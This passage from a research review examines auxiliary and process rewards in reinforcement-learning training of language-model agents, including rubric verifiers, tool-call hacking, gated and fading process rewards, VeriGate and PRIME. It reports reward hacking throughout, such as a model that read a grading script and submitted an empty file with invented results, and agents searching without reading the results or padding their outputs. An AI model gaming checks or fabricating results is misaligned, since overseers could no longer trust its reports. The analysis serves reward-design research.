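Something similar seems to have happened with the strong verifier. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they applied the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer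 or a heading, and the medical responses grew to 2.8 times their original length.

The judges without rubrics had instructions to rank a short, accurate response above a long one with several errors, which may have increased their preference for the original model. These judges were also language models. The researchers trained only once per setting and have not yet tested whether adding criteria for errors would fix the problem. Still, the disagreement matters for anyone who checks a training run against an outside benchmark. HealthBench scores rose with the strong verifier, but HealthBench also uses rubrics, and 76 per cent of their weight rewards the presence of particular content.

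Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign has the same limitation. It measures how closely the policy has approached the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

### Searching without using the results

Research agents can earn rewards by citing or retrieving evidence that has no effect on their answers. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. An agent that already knows a country's capital can run a well-formed search, ignore the results and answer from memory. It earns both the format reward and the answer reward, but it will probably also ignore the results when its memory is wrong.

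Ma and colleagues retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a wider set of tools and only format and answer rewards. Web searches rose to 94.6 per cent of its calls, and it almost stopped opening the pages it found. They count this as tool-call hacking, but an agent could rely on one tool and still read its results carefully. In a more direct test, they replaced everything a tool returned with the word "content", and DeepResearcher carried on reasoning as if it had found the information. They describe this as typical but show only one example and give no rate.

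Their remedy gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages. Three rewards then link claims to evidence.

- The citation reward is +1 for a step whose declaration is well formed and whose identifiers exist, and −1 otherwise.
- The sensitivity reward tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence. The software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and checks how far the probability of "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent had declared the results unhelpful, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage, and the probability should rise.
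- The answer-support reward comes from a judge that scores how well the cited passages support the final answer. As accuracy improves, training shifts weight from this reward to correctness.

When used alone, the citation reward is easy to game, since an agent that declares every result unhelpful and cites nothing earns +1 each time. The answer-support reward should discourage this, at least early in training, because an answer with no cited evidence has little to support it. The sensitivity reward gives the agent more for trusting the inserted passage, which only has to look relevant, whether or not it is true. Agents like those in *EchoSpec* already accepted the first passage that stated an answer, and this reward could reinforce that habit.

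On two sets of questions that require combining facts, the new agent reached F1 scores of 54.9 and 68.3, compared with 50.3 and 61.2 for the retrained DeepResearcher. The rewards may not account for the whole gain, because the new agent was also first trained on worked examples written by GPT-5, though training on those examples alone gave much lower scores. Without the answer-support reward, training was unstable and often collapsed. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool, the new agent lost 1.7 points on a set of biomedical questions and DeepResearcher lost 7.1.

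### Shortcuts past the final check

Agents also exploit checks on the final result, so dropping the auxiliary rewards would not remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on multi-step data and programming tasks that offered shortcuts. One model read the script that checked submissions, saw that the script never opened the required model file, and handed in an empty file with invented results.

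The share of runs with such an exploit ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1-Zero but whose training relied less on reinforcement learning. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Restricting access to the checking files and tightening the checks cut the average rate from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no change in task success.

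### What makes an auxiliary reward gameable

Together, the experiments suggest that a policy can game an auxiliary reward if it can raise that reward without improving the answer, it can find a way to do so during training, and no other part of the reward offsets the gain.

The rubric study is the clearest case of a reward that can rise without better answers. Most of its criteria only check whether a response mentions a particular fact, and a response can always mention one more. The Qwen process reward model had a form of the same weakness, because a response with no mathematics contains no mathematical errors. More accurate judging helps only when the verifier is misapplying the rule. If a worse answer can score higher even under a correctly applied rule, the designer has to change the rule.

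CHERRL shows that the effect of a flaw also depends on whether the policy can find it. A bonus for friendly closings was worth 0.5 in both tasks, yet the policy was exploiting it by step 68 in one and never did so in the other. Similarly, the token search against the small Skywork model found a string that almost quadruples the score, but such a string is dangerous only if the policy might write something like it, and a policy in training has no access to the gradients used to find it.

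The last condition concerns how much the behaviour lowers the rest of the reward. As with the milestone bonus described earlier, gaming raises the total reward whenever the bonus exceeds that loss. In CHERRL, self-praise therefore raised the total as long as it lowered the clean score by less than 0.5. In *One Policy Is Enough*, extra tool calls did not lower the chemistry agent's reward until the reward counted precision. Before that change, 97 per cent of the agent's attempts used up the call budget without giving an answer. Afterwards, it always finished.

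A designer can work out in advance how much reward a known behaviour would lose, and can often see from the rule whether a worse answer could score higher. Predicting which exploits a policy will find is much harder, because they change with the policy, the length of training and the difficulty of the task. When Thaman made the tasks harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, exploit rates rose for all 13 models. The two Claude models that had used no shortcuts on the standard tasks used them in 1.2 and 1.8 per cent of the harder ones.

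## Experiments that gate, fade or retrain the auxiliary reward

The most direct way to test whether an auxiliary reward helps is to train the same model with and without it. When two runs differ only in their rewards, any difference in results comes from the rewards or from chance. Several recent comparisons also vary when the auxiliary reward applies, how long it lasts and which model assigns it.

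### A process reward that fades to zero

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained an agent to edit film trailers on 797 tasks they made from 49 films and their released trailers. In Content Selection the agent chooses shots, in Narrative Sequencing it orders them, and in Rough Cut it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut it adds dialogue, music and transitions and renders the video. The agent can look at frames, measure the sound and run editing commands for up to 100 turns.

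Each run trained the policy, Qwen3.5-9B, for 50 updates on the same 716 tasks. The answer reward scored the finished edit from 0 to 1. For the first two kinds of task, software compared the edit with the real trailer. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied 60 per cent of the score for Rough Cut and all of it for Fine Cut. The process reward for each turn was the average of three scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gave 1 for new evidence or a useful edit, 0 for routine file operations and −1 for an error.

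GRPO standardised the process scores among rollouts of the same task at the same turn number, then added them to the answer advantage with a weight of λ:

advantage of a turn = answer advantage + λ × process advantage

One run used only the answer reward. A second kept λ at 0.5 throughout. A third kept λ at 0.5 for 20 updates, then reduced it to zero by update 30, using λ = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³ at update u. The researchers tested each final model four times on 81 tasks from six other films.

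| Measure | Untrained | Answer reward only | Fixed process weight | Fading process weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Rollouts that hit a budget limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
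| Tool calls per rollout | 61 | 52 | 166 | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the answer reward fell. The agent continued gathering evidence and often ran out of turns or context before it delivered an edit. Its Content Selection score was 0.482, almost the same as the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every shot.

The edits themselves may not have got worse. If every rollout that hit a limit scored zero, those that finished averaged 0.334/0.559, or about 0.60, well above the 0.41 of the agent trained on answers alone. This estimate is rough, because a rollout that runs out of budget can still leave a usable file, and the ones that finished may have had easier tasks.

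The scoring rules may explain why the agent put off finishing. Suppose eight rollouts reach the same turn. Seven inspect new footage and score 1, while the eighth writes its answer file, which the judge treats as routine and scores 0. The eighth rollout's standardised score is −2.47, or about −1.24 after multiplying by λ. Unless its answer advantage is above 1.24, the update makes writing the file less likely. The repetition penalty also applied only when the agent ran the same command and got the same output three turns in a row. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the agent making three times as many tool calls.

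Fading the auxiliary reward's weight removed most of the problem and kept some of the new behavior. The agent trained this way usually finished, and it looked at 130 images per rollout, compared with 84 for the agent rewarded only for its answers.

The evidence that fading beats the answer reward alone is weaker than the evidence that the fixed weight did harm. Zhao and colleagues chose to fade between updates 20 and 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run, so they fitted the schedule to the failure it was meant to prevent. A designer with a new task would have to run an experiment that fails before knowing when to start fading. They also trained each version only once. Verma put the standard deviation between identical search-agent runs at about 5 percentage points, and if video editing varies as much, an overall gain of 0.034 could easily be chance. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain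 the jump from 0.3 to 44.1 per cent in unfinished rollouts. Comparing the faded run with a smaller constant weight, or with a fixed-weight run stopped at update 20, would have shown whether the fading itself mattered.

### Why the longest task gained

Fine Cut accounts for nearly 90% of the net gain from the fading weight, and it was the only task that improved under the fixed weight. It was also the longest task, taking the untrained model 87 turns, compared with 15 to 22 for the others.

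Zhao and colleagues suggest that the credit assignment problem was worse on Fine Cut because its rollouts mix more good and bad turns. They had the process judge label each turn of the untrained model as positive, neutral or negative, and measured the mixture as

2 × min(n₊, n₋) / (n₊ + n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative turns. The measure is 0 if all the turns that are not neutral have the same label and 1 if the two labels are equally common. It was 0.65 for Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other tasks. A turn-by-turn score can push good and bad turns in opposite directions, and on this task the benefit was apparently larger than the cost of the extra searching.

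This explanation rests on four kinds of task, which differ in more than length. Fine Cut is also the only one scored entirely by a language model, and that model and the process judge both belong to the Gemini family. If both tend to score the same edits highly, training on one could raise the other's scores. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Rough Cut also depends mostly on a judge's scores and gained nothing.

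### Hard gates, soft gates and no gate

Fading limits how long the process reward lasts. A gate limits which rollouts can earn it. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, compared three versions on mathematics problems with three linked questions. During training, the model had to answer the last question, usually a proof, after reading solutions to the first two. It got no such hints when tested. A language model judged whether the proof was correct and rated its reasoning p from 1 to 5. With a hard gate, the reward was

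r = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) if the proof is correct

r = 0 otherwise

The soft gate let wrong proofs receive some reward, and the version without a gate added the two parts of the reward. Accuracy was 45.65 per cent with the hard gate, 41.30 with the soft gate and 39.13 with no gate. Without a gate, 34.2 per cent of wrong responses had a reasoning score of at least 3.

The test set has only 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead amounts to about two problems over the soft gate and three over no gate. Tu and colleagues also changed the base reward from 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.7, and the three settings gave accuracies of 45.65, 42.75 and 42.03 per cent. These settings should train the model identically. With only two rollouts per problem, the size of the gap between their rewards cancels in GRPO, as described earlier, and these changes to the base reward cannot alter which rollout ranks higher. A gap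 of 3.6 points can therefore arise with no real difference in the training signal, and the hard gate beat the soft gate by only 4.4 points.

The reward formula also limits what the gate could have changed. The judge's instructions capped the score of a wrong proof at 3. If the ungated version used the same weights, a wrong proof earned at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7, so a correct proof outranked a wrong one even without the gate. Removing the gate then affects only pairs of wrong proofs, so the 6.5-point loss, if it is real, came from teaching the model to prefer some wrong proofs to others.

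Most of H²R's improvement seems to come from the hints. A general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 19.6 per cent after ordinary GRPO training and 34.8 per cent with H²R. When the researchers kept the H²R reward but supplied hints from a different problem, the model scored 21.7 per cent.

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a model to compare two long answers and choose the better one, searching Wikipedia, arXiv papers or medical literature before it decided. The reward was 1 for the right choice, plus 0.5 for using the right tool, but only if the choice was right. The effect of this gate was visible in the agent's behaviour.

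With the answer reward alone, the model searched too little, wrote shorter responses and judged less accurately. When it could earn the tool reward even after a wrong choice, it searched too much, both during and after training. Hu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they don't report that version's accuracy, so the effect on accuracy is unclear. Doubling the weight of the gated tool reward made no significant difference; average accuracies for the two weights were 86.9 and 89.6 per cent.

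The task suits a gate unusually well because the gate rarely leaves the model without a signal. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so all five rollouts in a group fail only about 3 per cent of the time.

### What a gate leaves open

A gate only separates rollouts that pass from rollouts that fail. If the answer reward has more than two levels, the process reward can still overturn the ranking among those that pass. The reward in *R²-Write*, described earlier, is an example:

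R = αRₐ + (1 − α)Rₚ if Rₐ > 0, and R = Rₐ otherwise

Rₐ is 1 for a win over the reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and Rₚ runs from −1 to 1. If α is 0.5, a text that ties after perfect reflections earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. A text that wins after entirely unsound reflections earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, the same as a text that loses.

To prevent this reversal, the worst possible win must earn more than the best possible tie. The worst win earns α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, and the best tie earns 0.5α + (1 − α) = 1 − 0.5α, so α must be greater than 0.8.

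| α | Best tie | Worst win | Worst tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

A loss always earns 0, so the worst win earns more than a loss only when α is above 0.5, and the worst tie earns more than a loss only when α is above two-thirds. When α is between two-thirds and 0.8, every text that passes the gate earns more than every text that fails, but a tie can still earn more than a win.

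The same calculation works for other reward scales. Let δ be the smallest gap between two passing levels of the answer reward and w the width of the process reward's range. The answer ranking is safe if αδ > (1 − α)w, or

α > w / (w + δ)

For the writing reward, δ = 0.5 and w = 2, so α must exceed 0.8. If the judge graded texts in steps of 0.1, α would have to exceed 0.95, leaving the process reward very little weight. With δ still at 0.5, rescaling the process reward to run from 0 to 1 would lower the limit to two-thirds. CONCUR avoids having to choose α by correcting the ranking directly in each group.

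A designer may not want the answer to always take priority over the reasoning. If the judge often confuses ties with wins, sound reasoning could be better evidence of quality than the verdict. But a designer who sets α to 0.5, expecting the gate to put the answer first, will sometimes see the reasoning outrank the answer.

### Using process scores only when every answer fails

A hard gate also has a drawback on difficult problems. When every rollout in a group fails, the answer reward gives no signal, and the gate removes the process signal too. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often this happens to two Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. All rollouts failed on 45.6 per cent of the MATH training prompts for the smaller model and 41.7 per cent for the larger. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the figures were 82.9 and 79.2 per cent, and a full pass of GRPO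 training lowered them by less than five percentage points.

VeriGate reverses the usual gate. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses only the answer reward. If every answer is wrong, training switches to a process reward model. If every answer is right, the group provides no training signal, as in ordinary GRPO.

When all answers in a group fail, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own process score and those of all later steps in the response. If a response has three steps with scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6, the first step gets 1.5 and the last gets 0.6. VeriGate then standardises these sums over every step in the group. This way, the model can learn from a promising opening even though the solution fails later.

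The following averages cover six mathematics benchmarks for the smaller model.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 24.8% |
| Process scores only, multiplied into one reward | 10.0% |
| The same process reward, only when every answer fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without its gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Results depend most on when the process reward applies. The crude method of multiplying the step scores into a single number greatly reduced performance when it replaced the answer reward. When used only on groups with no right answers, the same method did slightly better than the answer reward alone. VeriGate's step-by-step scores added only another 1.1 points.

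Agrawal and colleagues report a gain of about 20 per cent over GRPO, but this figure averages the relative gains on the benchmarks. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points, and more than two-thirds of that came from one set of competition problems. For the larger model, average accuracy rose from 42.0 to 43.6 per cent.

They also trained the smaller model only on problems it still failed on every attempt after a pass of ordinary training. It then solved 35.0 per cent of a standard set of 500 problems when trained with VeriGate, 36.4 per cent when trained on the multiplied process scores, and 20.0 per cent when trained on the answer reward alone. An imperfect process reward was therefore better than the answer reward, which gave almost no signal on these training problems. However, the policy trained on the multiplied scores showed signs of gaming, averaging 0.51 under the process reward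 model used in training and 0.03 under a second one. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14.

VeriGate partly protects against gaming because it compares steps within a group. If the policy learned a style that raised every summed score by the same amount, the advantages would not change. But padding a single response with extra steps still works. Suppose one failed response has two steps and another has four, and all six steps score 0.5. The first step of the short response has a sum of 1.0 and that of the long one has a sum of 2.0. The average sum across the group is 1.08, so the update favours the first step of the long response even though the steps are equally good. Cheng and colleagues blamed this summing of step scores for the collapse of their models. In VeriGate, the sums affect only groups with no right answers, so padding stops helping the policy once some of its answers succeed.

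The H²R and VeriGate results conflict on whether to rank failed attempts. H²R's three-problem difference is only slight evidence that such rankings do harm, and VeriGate's gains are also modest. The two also ranked different things, since H²R's judge gave each failed proof a single score, while VeriGate's scorer rated each step. VeriGate could therefore credit a sound opening without crediting the steps after it.

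### Adding the outcome to every step

Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, use process scores in every group and shift them according to the final result. Their method cuts a response into segments at points where the model was most uncertain about the next token. A process reward model gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. The advantage of every token in a segment is

(process score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (answer reward − group mean)

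The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The answer reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, before a penalty for excessive length. If half the answers in a group are right, the group mean is 0 and the advantages are as follows.

| | Segment scored 0.9 | Segment scored 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.38 | −0.04 |
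| Wrong answer | 0.38 | −2.04 |

The update still reinforces a good step in a wrong answer, but much less than one in a right answer. The shift is weakest where failures are most common. If only one of eight answers is right, the group mean is −0.75, and a segment scored 0.9 in a wrong answer has an advantage of 1.13. If all eight are wrong, the advantage depends only on the process scores.

On the MATH test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 64.4 per cent with PRPO, compared with 61.2 with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 69.8 to 72.0. The test had 500 problems, so the smaller model's gain is about one standard error if the two scores are treated as independent. Simply adding the average process score to the answer reward brought the smaller model to 64.0 per cent, so the shift may have contributed little to accuracy.

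When Ding and colleagues trained the larger model on process scores alone, its responses got shorter and ended as meaningless fragments, much like the "Thank you." replies described earlier. When they kept the answer shift but standardised the process scores against the current rollouts instead of using fixed constants, the smaller model reached 64.0 per cent and then fell to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data. Its best checkpoint did about as well as that of the fixed-constant version, so comparing only the best checkpoints would miss the collapse.

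The position of the cuts mattered even more. Accuracy was 29.8 per cent with segments of equal length and 2.4 per cent with random cuts, although both runs used the same process reward model and answer reward. Ding and colleagues suggest that badly placed cuts put sound and faulty reasoning into one segment, so that any single score is wrong for part of it. Adding the answer reward to every token did not protect the model from poor process scores.

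### Retraining the scorer during the run

A fixed scorer judges text that looks less and less like its training data as the policy changes. An alternative to limiting its influence is to keep training it. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called PRIME, which does this without labels for individual steps. The scorer is itself a language model. Its reward for a token is

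β × log(scorer's probability of the token / reference model's probability of the token)

where β is a constant. Added over a response, these rewards predict whether the answer is right. After each batch, PRIME checks the answers and trains the scorer to give higher totals to right responses than to wrong ones. The scorer learns from final results, but its prediction divides into a reward for each token.

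PRIME needed only 40 per cent as many steps as training on answer rewards alone to reach the same average answer reward, and its final average was 6.9 per cent higher. When Cui and colleagues froze the scorer, it became worse at telling right responses from wrong ones as training went on, while the retrained scorer did not. This supports the idea that a frozen scorer goes out of date, though retraining against final answers also passes any fault in the answer check on to the scorer.

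Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, retrain a scorer that writes out its reasoning before it judges a step. Each step gets three verdicts of 1 or −1, and its reward is

R = outcome + average verdict

The outcome is 1 for success and −1 for failure, so a step in a failed rollout can earn at most 0 and a step in a successful one at least 0. Process scores can make the two rewards equal, but they cannot make a step in a failed rollout earn more than a step in a successful one.

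The scorer's own reward for each verdict is R × verdict. Suppose a rollout fails, and two of the three verdicts on one of its steps were favourable. The average verdict is 1/3, so R is −2/3. Each favourable verdict earns −2/3 and the unfavourable one earns 2/3. A successful rollout instead pushes the scorer towards favourable verdicts. The scorer therefore learns to agree with the final outcome, which makes it harder to game but may also make it worse at recognising a good step in a failed attempt.

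RLAnything can also rewrite tasks that have become too easy or too hard. Each row of the table adds one part of the system.

| Training | Computer tasks | Household game | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 39.0% | 31.3% |
| Policy only, fixed scorer | 48.3% | 51.1% | 38.8% |
| Scorer retrained as well | 49.6% | 55.6% | 40.0% |
| Tasks adapted as well | 52.1% | 60.2% | 43.2% |

Retraining the scorer improved all three results slightly. On the computer tasks, which the agent had also trained on, the gain was about three tasks in 230. In coding, where the scorer is a model that writes tests for programs, retraining raised the share of correct tests from 27.8 to 73.3 per cent, but the policy's accuracy rose by only 1.2 points. A much better scorer does not necessarily train a much better policy, perhaps because the policy also learned from the final outcome. Wang and colleagues report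 that retraining also improved the scorer's step judgements on the other two tasks, so any bias towards the outcome did not cancel the benefit there.

### When the answer reward is enough

The evidence for process rewards is stronger when a scorer can check a step against something other than its wording. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, built a scorer called DataPRM for agents that analyse data by writing code. They first tried three process reward models meant for general or mathematical reasoning, but using these models to choose among several solutions gave worse results than taking the most common answer.

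The general models made two kinds of mistake. They missed silent errors, in which code runs without an error message but does the wrong thing. In one example, an agent reported that its map showed a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around planned roads, but the zone was missing from the image. The models also penalised useful exploration. They treated a wrong guess at a column name as a serious fault, even though the agent learns something about the file from the resulting error message.

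DataPRM can run its own code to inspect the files and intermediate results. It uses three levels of reward so that it scores a mistake the agent can correct differently from one that ruins the analysis. A policy trained with it scored 78.73 per cent on DABench and 64.84 per cent on TableBench, both data-analysis benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues report that both scores were higher than those from training on answer rewards alone.

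In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, that answer rewards alone can be enough even for agents with long tasks, provided that training explores widely enough. Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If a policy succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, a group of eight rollouts has an 85 per cent chance of containing no success, while a group of 64 has a 27 per cent chance. More rollouts can thus restore the signal that VeriGate gets from its process scores, without a scorer that the policy could learn to exploit. They cannot help with a task on which the policy never succeeds.

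Wider exploration helps less when good and bad turns are mixed together. Fine Cut already had a graded answer reward, so its rollouts probably differed enough in reward, and the difficulty was in knowing which of roughly 65 turns had caused the differences. Averaging over more rollouts would make this somewhat clearer. Sullivan and Koller proved that GRPO can also separate a shared opening from what follows, but rollouts of that length have little text in common after the first few turns. On the three shorter tasks, the answer reward alone did about as well as the fading process reward, which is consistent with Pu and colleagues' position.

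How much of the agent's budget the rewarded behaviour uses matters as much as the length of the task. DataPRM's scorer can check whether a step worked. The video-editing judge mostly rewarded signs of careful work, such as looking at new footage, and each look used up part of a limited budget. Even on a long task where it helps at first, a process reward of that kind needs to be paired with a strong answer reward or switched off at a set point in training.

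None of these comparisons shows whether process rewards are the best use of the extra computation. Ding and colleagues ran their scorer on eight additional processors, and each training step took 80.8 seconds instead of 46.8. A run that rewarded only final answers could have used the same resources to sample far more rollouts per problem, as Pu and colleagues recommend.
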